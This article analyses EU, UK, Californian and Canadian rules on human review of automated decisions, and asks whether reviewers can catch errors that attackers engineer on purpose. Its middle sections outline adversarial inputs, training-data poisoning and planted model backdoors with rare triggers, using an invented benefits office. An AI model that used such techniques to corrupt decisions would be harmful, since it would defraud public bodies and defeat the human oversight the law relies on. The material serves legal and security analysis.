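# Legal requirements for human review of AI decisions as a safeguard against deliberately engineered errors

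## Human review duties and errors caused on purpose

Organisations that use artificial intelligence (AI) to make or prepare decisions about people must, as a legal safeguard, have a person oversee the system, take part in the decision, or reconsider it afterwards. Lawmakers impose these duties, known generally as oversight mandates, on uses where a mistake can deprive someone of a job, a loan or an income.

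Two provisions of European Union law are the main examples. Article 22 of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. Where a contract or the person's consent permits such a decision, the organisation must still offer human intervention. Article 14 of the AI Act (consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page) requires providers to build high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. This oversight includes noticing malfunctions, staying aware of the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output (automation bias), and overriding or stopping the system.

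A system is high-risk if it serves a sensitive use listed in the Act, such as recruitment, credit scoring or public benefits, or forms part of certain regulated products. Article 22 already applies, but Article 14 does not yet apply to the listed uses. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the starting date for those uses, after an amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed it from 2 August 2026.

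These duties rest on the plausible idea that a person with training and authority can catch at least some of the errors a machine makes across thousands of cases. One criticism is that this holds for accidental errors but not for planned ones, because an attacker who expects human review can aim for an error the reviewer has no means of seeing. Neither Article 22 of the GDPR nor Article 14 of the AI Act mentions attackers, though the AI Act covers attacks in a separate article. The strength of this criticism depends on what the machine does and where in the process the reviewer and the attacker intervene.

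### From data to recommendation

The AI Act's definition of an AI system, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, covers machines that infer from their input how to generate "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". Inference distinguishes these systems from older software, in which a programmer writes the rule (pay the benefit if monthly income is below a set amount) and anyone with access can read it. In a machine-learning system, the developers supply examples and a computer works out a rule that fits them.

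*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a report for the US standards agency NIST, describes two stages of machine learning. In training, developers give a model (a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers) past cases with the right answers, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers until the model's answers differ as little as possible from the right ones. In deployment, the model predicts the answers to new cases. For a benefits system, the past cases might be several years of claims with their final decisions, and a new case might be a form, a payslip and a photograph of an identity card.

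The model usually outputs a number. It might give a claim a score of 0.93 for "valid", and the software then recommends approval if the score is above a threshold that somebody chose, say 0.80. Similarly, a face recognition system computes a similarity score for two photographs and reports a match if the score is high enough.

The reviewer sees the recommendation, the file and perhaps the score, but often not the reason for the recommendation. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview, one motive for the law is that people often cannot find out why a system made a prediction, which makes it hard to judge whether, for instance, an applicant for a public benefit has been unfairly disadvantaged. Some newer systems write out an explanation, but it comes from the same system as the recommendation, so tampering that distorts one can distort the other.

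### Who runs the system, and where the reviewer stands

The AI Act splits responsibility between a provider and a deployer. The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its own work. If a company sells claims software to a ministry, the company is the provider and the ministry is the deployer. A ministry that builds its own software is both. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and give them the support they need. The Act calls these people "natural persons". Here, "reviewer" means anyone who checks an AI system's output, before or after it takes effect.

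Knowledge of the system is divided among the provider, the deployer and the reviewer. The provider usually knows how the model was built but never sees the claims. The deployer sees the claims but may know little about the training data. The reviewer sees one file at a time, on a screen the provider designed and at a pace the deployer set.

Human reviewers can be involved at different points in a decision. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page, a collection of examples of high-risk systems, describes a chatbot that answers a case handler's legal questions about a claim for care benefits. The handler then grants or refuses the claim. In another example, a system analyses whether someone qualifies for unemployment benefit, for how long and in what amount, and recommends a result for a case handler to approve.

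Some offices have a person review only part of the work. The European Commission describes a system that searches applications for signs of fraud and passes any it flags to a case handler. The handler never sees an application that the system wrongly leaves unflagged.

Where the system issues decisions itself, a human reviewer either monitors approval rates, error reports and odd patterns across thousands of outputs, halting the system if something looks wrong, or steps in only after a decision, when the person concerned objects. The Irish Data Protection Commission's public guidance, *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, states that the safeguards around automated decisions may include a right to obtain human intervention, present one's point of view and challenge the result.

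Reviewers in these positions can notice very different things. Someone who approves each claim has the whole file but perhaps only minutes to read it. Someone who monitors totals sees a file only if a pattern leads them to it. People complain about decisions that hurt them, so a mistake in the applicant's favour rarely leads to a complaint.

### Ordinary errors and engineered errors

Ordinary errors occur where the system happens to be weak, such as on a blurred scan, a claimant with four part-time jobs, or a type of household that is rare in the past data. They benefit some people and harm others, and nobody chooses which. The weaknesses behind them also last for a while, so people can learn about them. The provider can run the system on old cases with known answers and count the mistakes. A reviewer who has seen the system make mistakes on five self-employed claimants will look harder at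 the sixth.

An engineered error is a wrong AI output that someone has caused on purpose, by tampering with the input, the training data or the model. Vassilev and colleagues call such attacks integrity violations, meaning deliberate interference that makes a system perform against its intended objectives and produce outputs that suit the attacker. They do not cover inaccuracy that results from flawed design without an adversary.

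A wrongful approval can look the same to a reviewer whether a smudge or a fraudster caused it. But an attacker chooses errors that bring a gain, so deliberate errors tend to favor the attacker. A good accuracy figure gives little assurance against them, because it describes the ordinary cases on which the provider tested the system. A system that gets 98 of every 100 test claims right can still get the attacker's claim wrong every time.

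An attacker can also adapt to the check. Suppose an office starts to examine every claim above 2,000 euros by hand. Blurred scans will still turn up above and below that amount, but an attacker who learns of the rule will keep claims below it.

Ordinary forgery also fits the definition. If a claimant forges a payslip with a false salary, the system may read it perfectly and still make the wrong recommendation, because someone has tampered with the input. A clerk could fall for the same payslip, and offices dealt with such fraud long before AI. Machine learning adds errors that people can cause by exploiting how the system works, and that a person looking at the same evidence might never have made.

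### Three places to interfere

An adversarial example is an input, meaning the material about a single case, that someone has altered so that the AI system misjudges it. Vassilev and colleagues explain that in image recognition the change can be so small that people do not notice it and still judge the picture correctly, while the system puts it in a category the attacker chose. For example, a scanned payslip might show monthly earnings of 2,900 euros to anyone who reads it, while the system extracts 900. A reviewer who sees only the extracted figure would find a low income and an approval that seems sensible, and would have to open the scan to see that the numbers disagree.

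Fraudsters have already tried to fool AI checks to claim benefits, though by cruder means. Vassilev and colleagues report that ID.me, a US face recognition service that several state agencies relied on to verify identity, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. People wore masks, used deepfakes (realistic AI-made images or video) or presented pictures of other people to claim pandemic unemployment payments. The figure covers only attempts that the company noticed, so it doesn't show how many others got through. US federal prosecutors say a New Jersey man used wigs to get fake driving licences past the service as part of a 2.5 million dollar fraud. A person watching the video might well have spotted some of the masks, which counts in favour of human review.

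In data poisoning, an attacker tampers with the training data so that the finished model makes the errors the attacker wants. Suppose the archive of past claims contains false records in which everyone who named a certain employer had a valid claim. The system learns this pattern and recommends approval for later claimants who name that employer. The reviewer sees an ordinary form and a confident recommendation, but not the tampering, which happened months earlier in data that no reviewer opens.

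Vassilev and colleagues distinguish poisoning that degrades a whole model from targeted poisoning, which changes its answers in only a few cases. The first kind usually causes a sharp drop in standard performance figures. Targeted poisoning barely changes those figures, and Vassilev and colleagues describe it as notoriously hard to defend against.

Someone can also tamper with the model itself to plant a backdoor, a hidden fault that produces errors only when a chosen trigger is present. For example, a benefits office might buy software whose model came from an outside supplier, where a dishonest employee had planted a backdoor. The system would handle claims normally unless the free-text box contained a particular harmless-looking phrase, and then it would recommend approval. Vassilev and colleagues point out that the trigger has to be rare in normal use, since otherwise it would harm the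 system's everyday performance and make users suspicious. This also means that ordinary testing will probably miss the backdoor. Poisoned training data can introduce backdoors as well, so these last two routes overlap. In research on face recognition, the triggers have included sunglasses and earrings, which a reviewer would be unlikely to question.

Where the traces are depends on where the tampering happened. An altered scan is in the claimant's own file, where a reviewer can at least open it. Poisoned records and altered models are held by the provider or its suppliers, and the only sign in an affected claim's file may be a detail that looks ordinary.

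### The benefits office

In an invented example, a benefits office receives 10,000 claims a month. An AI system recommends approval or refusal for each, and a reviewer signs each decision. The office is the deployer, and the company that sold it the system is the provider. The arrangement closely resembles the European Commission's unemployment example, so the system would count as high-risk. In 50 of the 10,000 claims, an engineered error leads the system to recommend approval when the right decision is refusal. The system will also get some of the other 9,950 wrong by accident.

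Fifty engineered errors in 10,000 claims is one in 200, so a reviewer who handles 40 claims a day would see about one a week, with nothing marking it as an error. If all 50 are approved, the office's approval rate rises by half a percentage point, which someone who watches monthly totals could easily put down to chance. The 50 claimants won't complain, because they got what they asked for, whereas victims of engineered refusals would. On paper, the office still has a safeguard in the reviewer, who signs each decision and has the power to refuse a claim. Does that signature protect against the 50 errors?

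## GDPR Article 22: when a human takes enough part in a decision

If the reviewer who signs each claim in the benefits office takes a real part in the decision, Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply. If the reviewer signs whatever the system recommends, the decision counts as solely automated, and the office may make it only on one of three legal grounds. Regulators and courts have therefore had to work out how much a person must do before a decision no longer counts as solely automated.

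### From the French law of 1978 to the GDPR

The rule goes back to the French data protection law of 6 January 1978. The French parliament passed it after the newspaper *Le Monde* revealed in 1974 that the government planned to link files on citizens through a single identification number. Article 2 barred courts from basing a judgment about someone's behaviour on an automated profile of that person. Public offices and private firms could use such a profile, but not as their only basis for a decision.

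In 1995 the EU's Data Protection Directive extended the idea to every member state. Its Article 15 gave people a right not to be subject to a decision that significantly affected them and rested solely on automated processing meant to evaluate traits such as their creditworthiness or performance at work. In a 1992 memorandum on the draft, the European Commission had warned that a human decision-maker may give too much weight to a computer's result because it looks objective, and so abdicate responsibility.

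That describes automation bias, three decades before the AI Act. But Article 15 covered only decisions that rested solely on the machine. Read literally, it did not apply when an official deferred to the machine, because the official still took the decision. Germany's Federal Court of Justice took roughly that view of the German version of the rule in 2014, holding that a credit score fell outside the rule if it merely gave a person a basis for a decision that the person still had to take.

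### The right, the exceptions and the safeguards

The GDPR replaced the directive in May 2018, and its Article 22 governs solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Automated processing includes profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate someone's characteristics or predict their behaviour. The Article 29 Working Party, which then brought together the EU's data protection authorities, explained the rule in *Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling* (2018), known as WP251. WP251 gives the grant or denial of a social benefit as an example of a legal effect, so approvals in the benefits office count as well as refusals.

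The authorities read Article 22 as a ban that applies even if the person does not invoke it, although the text speaks of a "right". The Court of Justice of the EU took the same view in 2023. An organisation can make a solely automated decision of this kind only if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Tighter conditions apply to sensitive data such as health records.

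An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must offer human intervention and let the person state their point of view and contest the decision. When a law authorises the decision, that law must include suitable safeguards.

A benefits office would normally need such a law, because it has no contract with claimants and consent means little from someone who needs the money to pay rent. Germany has one in section 31a of Book X of the Social Code, which lets an authority issue a decision entirely by machine if there is no reason for an official to deal with the individual case. A refugee's foreign payslips might well be such a reason, but an engineered error probably would not be, because the attacker wants the claim to look routine.

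A reviewer who takes part before a decision can keep it outside Article 22 altogether. Human intervention under the article's safeguards comes after the decision, and only if the person affected asks for it, so it will not reach the 50 planted approvals.

### What makes a decision "solely" automated

Under WP251, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. If an employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles without actually influencing the result, the decision is still solely automated. Oversight has to be more than a "token gesture". The person needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and has to consider all the relevant data. The authorities also expect organisations to record the degree and stage of human involvement when they assess the risks of the processing.

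Suppose, again with invented figures, that the benefits office's system gets 2 per cent of the 9,950 ordinary claims wrong, which is 199 claims. The reviewers correct all of these but approve all 50 claims with engineered errors. They have overridden 199 of 10,000 recommendations, and each override is evidence that somebody read a file and had the power to change the outcome. A regulator would probably find the human involvement meaningful and Article 22 inapplicable, although the reviewers stopped none of the engineered errors.

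The duty to consider all the relevant data helps with some attacks. A reviewer who opens the scan of the altered payslip, as WP251 seems to require, can see that the system misread it. But if the claimant has forged the payslip itself, the reviewer can consider every document in the file and still reach the wrong answer. Under WP251, a person who intervenes after a complaint should also consider any additional information from the person affected. This helps when the system has wronged an honest claimant but is little use when the claimant is the attacker. The guidelines do not require independent evidence, meaning information that neither the system nor the attacker has handled.

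### SCHUFA: when the score is the decision

The Court of Justice considered the literal reading of "solely" in case C-634/21, decided on 7 December 2023. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A woman whose loan application had failed after a negative SCHUFA report asked the agency how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It argued that it only prepared decisions and that the lenders made them.

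The Court disagreed and held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when agreeing, carrying out or ending a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The Court of Justice also worried about a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. The applicant could then ask the bank for an explanation that it did not have, while the agency that had one would have no duties to her under the rules on automated decisions.

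SCHUFA changed the test from whether a person was present to how much the machine's output influenced the result. This is closer to what matters in an attack, because when officials nearly always follow a score, anyone who can manipulate the score can nearly always control the outcome. If a software company calculated the scores for the benefits office and the office drew strongly on them, the company's scoring could itself be the decision under Article 22, even if an official signed the result.

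The Court did not define "strongly", and a high rate of agreement with the system is ambiguous evidence. Even reviewers who read each file with care will almost always agree with a system that is right 98 per cent of the time. Lawyers also disagree about whether the ruling covers recommendations that an organisation produces and uses itself, since SCHUFA passed its scores to somebody else. Bringing a decision under Article 22 gives the person affected more rights but does not make the score harder to manipulate.

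### Uber and Ola: what the reviewer has to have done

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined human involvement more concretely in rulings on the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had removed several drivers from its platform after its systems flagged signs of fraud. The company argued that employees in a specialist risk team had reviewed the cases and made the decisions, and a lower court accepted this in 2021. The appeal court disagreed because Uber had not shown that its staff's part in the decisions was more than symbolic. Uber had not adequately explained their qualifications, and nobody had spoken to the drivers first. In the Ola case, the court applied the rules on automated decisions to profiles of drivers, including a fraud probability score.

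These rulings require the company to show what happened in the risk team, because a driver cannot know. Similarly, the benefits office would have to explain who its reviewers are, what training they have and what they look at, since signatures alone would not be enough.

Speaking to the person is a good way to find an ordinary error, because someone with an innocent explanation for an odd pattern will give it. It could also expose an engineered error, if an attacker struggles to answer a question about an invented employer. But courts see only the cases people bring, and nobody sues over the human review behind an undeserved approval.

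### Dun & Bradstreet: what an explanation can reveal

Article 15 of the GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. The Court of Justice explained what this means in case C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated check by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit agency, suggested that she could not pay.

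The Court held that the agency had to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data to reach the result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because most people could not understand it. It may be enough to explain to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which weighs the interests on both sides. The Court tied this right to an explanation to the safeguards in Article 22, because a person who does not know why a decision went against them can hardly contest it.

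Explanations of this kind could expose some engineered errors. Suppose someone tampers with the benefits system so that it misreads the income of claimants from one district and recommends refusal. A claimant learns that the system recorded an income of 2,900 euros and would have approved the claim at 900, and points out that their payslip shows 900. The explanation works here because the claimant knows their real income and has a reason to object, which a claimant wrongly approved through tampering would lack.

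### Why meeting Article 14 does not settle Article 22

Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) that a system with proper human oversight under Article 14 of the AI Act may still produce a solely automated decision. The AI Act does not change the GDPR, and one of the Act's recitals (the introductory paragraphs that explain a law's purpose) confirms that people keep their rights concerning solely automated decisions.

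Article 14 concerns the design of a system, while Article 22 concerns individual decisions about a person. In a hypothetical variant of the benefits office example, the system issues decisions by itself, and a trained official monitors approval rates on a dashboard and can stop the system. That could be reasonable oversight under Article 14, depending on the risk. But the official takes no part in deciding individual claims, so every decision is still solely automated and needs a ground under Article 22.

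If a caseworker studies each file and often departs from the system's recommendation, the decisions can fall outside Article 22. The system remains high-risk, though, and Article 14 of the AI Act will still cover it once that article takes effect. Until then, Article 22 is the EU's main general rule on human involvement in such decisions.

### Tests in the United Kingdom, California and Canada

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, in force since 5 February 2026. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

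The larger change is that an organisation no longer needs one of the three grounds for most decisions that do not use sensitive data, as long as it tells people about the decision and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest it. Strict limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data. A British benefits office whose system used only income and employment data could in principle stop having people review ordinary claims. No reviewer would then see planted approvals unless something else drew attention to them.

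The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), issued draft guidance on the new articles in 2026. Under its older *Guidance on AI and Data Protection*, decisions may already count as solely automated if staff regularly agree with a system's outputs and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed them. This partly solves the problem with agreement rates that SCHUFA left open, because the organisation can show notes and reasons as well as the number of overrides. But a reviewer can still write careful notes on a file when its decisive document is false.

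California's privacy regulator has written the most explicit test of human involvement. A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret an automated tool's output, review it together with any other information relevant to the decision, and have the authority to make or change the decision. The regulations apply to tools that replace or substantially replace human decision-making in significant decisions, such as those about jobs, loans or housing, and businesses using them must comply by 1 January 2027. Earlier drafts also covered tools that substantially facilitated a human decision, which would have been closer to the SCHUFA ruling.

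These rules don't apply to a public benefits office, because it is not a business, but they could cover a private insurer with a similar workflow if its decisions were of a listed kind. Looking at other relevant information is the element most likely to catch a planted error. If the insurer's reviewer compares the recommendation with an employer's own records, an attacker has to corrupt those records as well. But the regulations do not require the information to come from a separate source, so a second document uploaded by the same claimant would presumably be enough.

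Unlike Article 22, Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which binds federal departments, covers systems that assist officials as well as those that replace them, so a department cannot escape it by adding a reviewer. Before using a system, the department fills in a questionnaire that puts it on one of four impact levels, based on factors such as how seriously its decisions affect people and whether the effects can be undone. The system may decide without direct human involvement at the two lower levels, but a person must make the final decision at the two higher levels.

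This avoids much of the argument over whether human involvement was meaningful, because testing, monitoring and other duties apply either way. For the benefits office, the result would depend on the impact level. A scale based on harm to the people affected suits wrongful refusals better than wrongful approvals, which cost the public money. The 50 errors might go unreviewed at a lower level, and at a higher one the reviewer would have the same file as before.

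These tests, in the EU and elsewhere, cover the authority, competence and attention of the person who took part, and the weight given to the machine's output. None of them covers whether that person could have noticed a planted error. The criteria suit rules meant to stop organisations from leaving people subject to a machine's decisions with nobody to listen to them. But an organisation that meets them has shown only that a person decided, not that the person had any evidence the attacker hadn't tampered with.

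### The proposed change to Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. This package is separate from the AI Omnibus, which postponed parts of the AI Act. The amended article would set out when organisations may take solely automated decisions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. The proposal would also loosen the contract exception so that it covers a decision "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means".

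That second change matters because the necessity requirement has limited the use of automated decisions. Under WP251, automated processing is not necessary if an effective and less intrusive way to reach the same goal exists. A lender with a few dozen applications a week would struggle to show necessity, because its staff could probably read them all. Under the Commission's wording, having staff available would no longer count against the lender.

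The member states' governments in the Council of the EU did not at first accept the Commission's amendment to Article 22. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the digital rights network EDRi welcomed a Council draft that deleted the amendment and left the article unchanged. EDRi had feared that the amendment would make automated decisions easier to justify in contracts.

The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a compromise text of 21 May, amends Article 22 more mildly. It restores the deleted "right not to be subject to" a solely automated decision and keeps the duty to offer human intervention, a hearing and a way to contest the outcome. But its recital on Article 22 keeps the Commission's main point that an organisation is not prevented from automating a decision just because a human could also take it. If several automated solutions are equally effective, the organisation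 should choose the least intrusive one.

The next compromise text, in June, left both the recital and the amendment unchanged, according to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), a note from the member state then chairing the talks. The note's long list of the package's GDPR simplifications omits Article 22, which suggests that the chair regarded the change as a clarification, though it would be more than that for a lender that wants to do without reviewers.

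The governments announced their agreed negotiating position on 21 October 2026 in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* covers personal data, AI training, cookies and incident reporting but does not mention Article 22, so it does not show whether the agreed position keeps the June wording.

The European Parliament must settle its own position before final negotiations can begin. A joint draft report by its civil liberties and industry committees in June largely preserved the GDPR's safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). The whole Parliament had still not adopted a position after the Council's agreement, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* (2026), which drew on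 the privacy group noyb.

The benefits office would be little affected because it relies on a statute, not a contract. Private lenders, insurers and phone companies could find it easier to remove the reviewer from routine decisions. How much protection against engineered errors they would lose depends on what the reviewer could see. A reviewer who opened the original payslips would have caught some altered scans, while one who saw only the extracted figures would have caught almost none. None of the versions changes the meaning of "solely", so the tests in WP251 and SCHUFA would still determine which organisations need an exception.

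## AI Act Article 14: what effective human oversight requires

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This duty applies earlier than Article 22 of the GDPR, which depends on what a person did in a particular decision. If the screen in a benefits office hides information a reviewer needs, the company that sold the system may be in breach before anyone has decided a claim. The AI Omnibus postponed this duty without rewriting it, and the European Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 marks no change to Article 14.

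### Paragraphs 1 to 3: the design, the aim and the division of work

Paragraph 1 sets a general requirement that systems be designed for effective oversight, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools". If a benefits reviewer's screen showed the scanned payslip next to the extracted income, a misread figure would be easy to spot, so paragraph 1 could well stop some of the altered scans. But it does not list what a screen must show, and the Act does not define "effectively".

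Under paragraph 2, human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, in particular those that persist despite the other requirements for high-risk systems. Those requirements cover risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The reviewer is therefore a backstop for risks that these measures miss. Deliberate attacks make this role difficult, because the ones that reach the reviewer are those the technical defences failed to stop.

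A wrongful refusal clearly concerns fundamental rights, because it denies someone money they are entitled to. The 50 engineered approvals cost the public money, but it is harder to say whose health, safety or rights they damage, unless the attacker claims in the name of a real person who later needs the benefit. A provider could therefore argue that measures focused on refusals satisfy paragraph 2.

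Article 14(2) covers risks from using the system for its intended purpose or under "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that the intended purpose is the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation, and that misuse is by definition a use outside that purpose. Whether submitting a doctored payslip counts as misuse depends on how Article 14 relates to Article 15, the Act's rule on cybersecurity.

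Under paragraph 3, the provider can build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The software in the benefits office might block a signature until the reviewer has opened the original documents, or the manual might recommend that reviewers open them and leave enforcement to the office. Both approaches seem to fit the text, but reviewers with a backlog are much more likely to keep opening the documents if the software requires it.

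Oversight measures must also match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. A system that decides benefits claims itself should therefore get stronger oversight than one that only makes recommendations.

### The five abilities in paragraph 4

Paragraph 4 lists what the provider must enable the people in charge of oversight to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". They must be able to:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor its operation;
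- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in the system's operation or bring it to a safe halt.

The word "enable" limits the provider's duty to making oversight possible, so a provider can comply even if the reviewers who use its system turn out to be bad at overseeing it.

People normally override a decision or stop the system after someone has noticed a problem. A reviewer who doesn't doubt a planted approval has no reason to reverse it, even if the override button is prominent. Stopping the system takes stronger grounds, because it leaves the office with thousands of claims and no recommendations, and few managers would accept that over one odd file. Stopping it also doesn't reverse payments the office has already made.

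The powers not to use the system and to halt it can both be exercised without suspecting a particular claim. Paragraph 4 lets a person decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, so an office could pick some claims at random and have a caseworker decide them without seeing the recommendation. A phrase that triggers a backdoor would not affect the caseworker, who would refuse the claim if the payslip showed too high an income, but a forged payslip would still get through. An office could also halt the system because its supplier had reported a break-in, before any reviewer had found a wrong decision. Article 14 makes these choices possible but does not require anyone to make them.

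Monitoring is the only one of the five abilities aimed at finding errors, which Article 14 describes as "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". This suits accidental failures. A provider that knows its system misreads faded scans can warn reviewers to check them more carefully. But the provider cannot warn them about a backdoor it has not discovered.

The attacker's claims may not look anomalous either. If, for example, 30 of the 50 wrongly approved claims named the same employer, someone able to search a whole month of claims might still find the pattern, but a reviewer who sees about one planted error a week almost certainly would not. The monitoring duty therefore helps more if the provider supplies tools for comparing claims, not only for reading them one by one.

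Interpretation can help reviewers catch some attacks. If the system lists the facts that most influenced its recommendation, and "monthly income: 900 euros" comes first, a careful reviewer may check the payslip. But interpretation does not test whether the input is true, so it does not help when the payslip itself is false.

Awareness of automation bias also requires no prior suspicion. It may lead a reviewer to open more scans, but it doesn't help them choose which ones. A reviewer can therefore have all five abilities and still approve the 50 claims, because three of the abilities help only indirectly with noticing errors, and the two that change the outcome usually depend on the reviewer having noticed one.

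### Paragraph 5: two people for remote identification

Paragraph 5 sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, typically by comparing a face on camera with a database of faces. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

Recital 73, the introductory paragraph of the Act that explains Article 14, says two people must check a match because a false one can have serious consequences for the person concerned. It adds that the two may belong to different organisations, that one may be the system's operator, and that an automatic record of each check in the logs can be enough.

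The two-person rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Much of the remote identification will probably happen in these fields, so the exception could be large.

The rule would not apply to the benefits office, whose system scores claims. Even if the office also compared claimants' selfies with their identity cards, the rule would not apply, because the Act treats confirming that someone is who they claim to be separately from remote identification. The masks and wigs that people used against ID.me were mostly meant to fool this kind of check.

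Paragraph 5 requires at least two people to verify an identification separately, but it does not require them to consult different evidence. Two officials who look at the same doctored photograph, one after the other, have each made a check, but both have relied on the attacker's evidence.

### The deployer's duties in Article 26

Article 26 requires the office that uses the system to follow the provider's instructions for use and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. VDE, a German association for electrical engineering and information technology, lists further tasks: implementing the oversight measures, ensuring that input data is relevant and sufficiently representative, and suspending use if risks or malfunctions arise.

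In the benefits office, competence would include knowing benefits law and how the system behaves. It is less clear whether it includes knowing how fraudsters attack such systems, a separate skill that few caseworkers have. Authority would mean that a reviewer can refuse a claim the system recommends approving, without having to justify the refusal to a manager who wants claims processed quickly.

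The support that Article 26 requires for human overseers presumably includes time, but the article sets no minimum. A reviewer who handles forty claims in an eight-hour day has 12 minutes for each. That could be enough to compare a payslip with an extracted figure, but hardly enough to phone an employer.

The duty on input data applies only as far as the office controls that data, and claimants supply their own documents. The duty also concerns relevance rather than accuracy, and a forged payslip is relevant to a claim for income support even though it is false.

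The office must monitor the system according to the instructions for use. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must inform the provider and the supervisory authority and suspend use. This duty may be the most useful against an attack that somebody has already spotted, since the provider can then warn every other office that bought the same model. But the instructions determine what the office watches for, and a provider who hasn't thought about attackers will not have included signs of an attack.

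The office must also keep the system's automatic logs, to the extent it controls them, for at least six months. Poisoned training data can cause harm long after the tampering, so an investigator who arrives a year later may find that the relevant logs are gone.

Recital 73 goes slightly further than Article 14 in helping reviewers notice errors. It describes mechanisms that guide and inform the overseer about whether, when and how to intervene. In the benefits office, the software might flag claims whose documents disagree with each other, so the reviewer would not have to find every suspicious file alone. But if the alerts come from the same model that the attacker has fooled, the planted claims will not be flagged. Recitals also create no duties of their own, though they help courts interpret a law.

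Under Article 27, a public benefits office must also assess the system's impact on fundamental rights before using it, and the assessment must describe how the office will carry out human oversight. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that this duty applies from 2 December 2027 and that the Commission is collecting comments until 15 January 2027 on a template that deployers will have to use once it is final.

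### Human involvement does not remove high-risk status

Human review does not exempt a high-risk system from Article 14, although under the GDPR a reviewer who takes a real part in a decision can take that decision outside Article 22. The law blog Data Protection Report (2026) quotes the Commission's draft classification guidelines as stating that human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk". The Commission reasons that a human in the process cannot change what the system is for. Article 14 therefore applies even if the benefits office has reviewers or the provider's contract requires a human check.

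Annex III of the Act lists the sensitive uses that make an AI system high-risk, including decisions on public benefits. A second group of high-risk systems falls under the product laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices. According to the European Commission, a system in this group must be a regulated product or a safety component of one, and the product must require assessment by an outside body.

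Article 6(3) exempts some Annex III systems that do not materially influence decisions from being classified as high-risk. A system can qualify if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already finished, detects departures from earlier decision patterns without replacing the human assessment, or prepares for an assessment. According to Data Protection Report, the Commission wants providers to read these conditions narrowly. A system that profiles people stays high-risk even if it meets one of them.

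This exemption could matter for engineered errors. Under the draft, software that extracts information from CVs can qualify, so by analogy a tool that only reads income figures from payslips might qualify too. But that tool is the part that an altered scan would cause to misread the figures. The guidelines probably close this gap when the tool feeds a scoring system. According to a summary on Mondaq, which publishes law firms' articles, the Commission treats several AI systems as one if they jointly have a material influence on an individual decision. A payslip reader that passes its figures to a caseworker, without a scoring system, might still fall outside Article 14.

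The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. They also appear to still be in draft. The Commission published them for consultation on 19 May 2026. Secure Privacy (2026), a compliance software company, reports that the Commission extended the deadline for comments to 23 July and planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026), dated 12 November, still refers to draft guidance.

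### When the duties begin

For Annex III systems, including the benefits system, the high-risk duties start on 2 December 2027. For the Annex I group, they start on 2 August 2028, a year later than first planned. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) confirmed both dates in December 2026. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the Omnibus does not make these dates depend on the publication of technical standards, so a provider may have to comply with Article 14 before there is an agreed way to show that it does.

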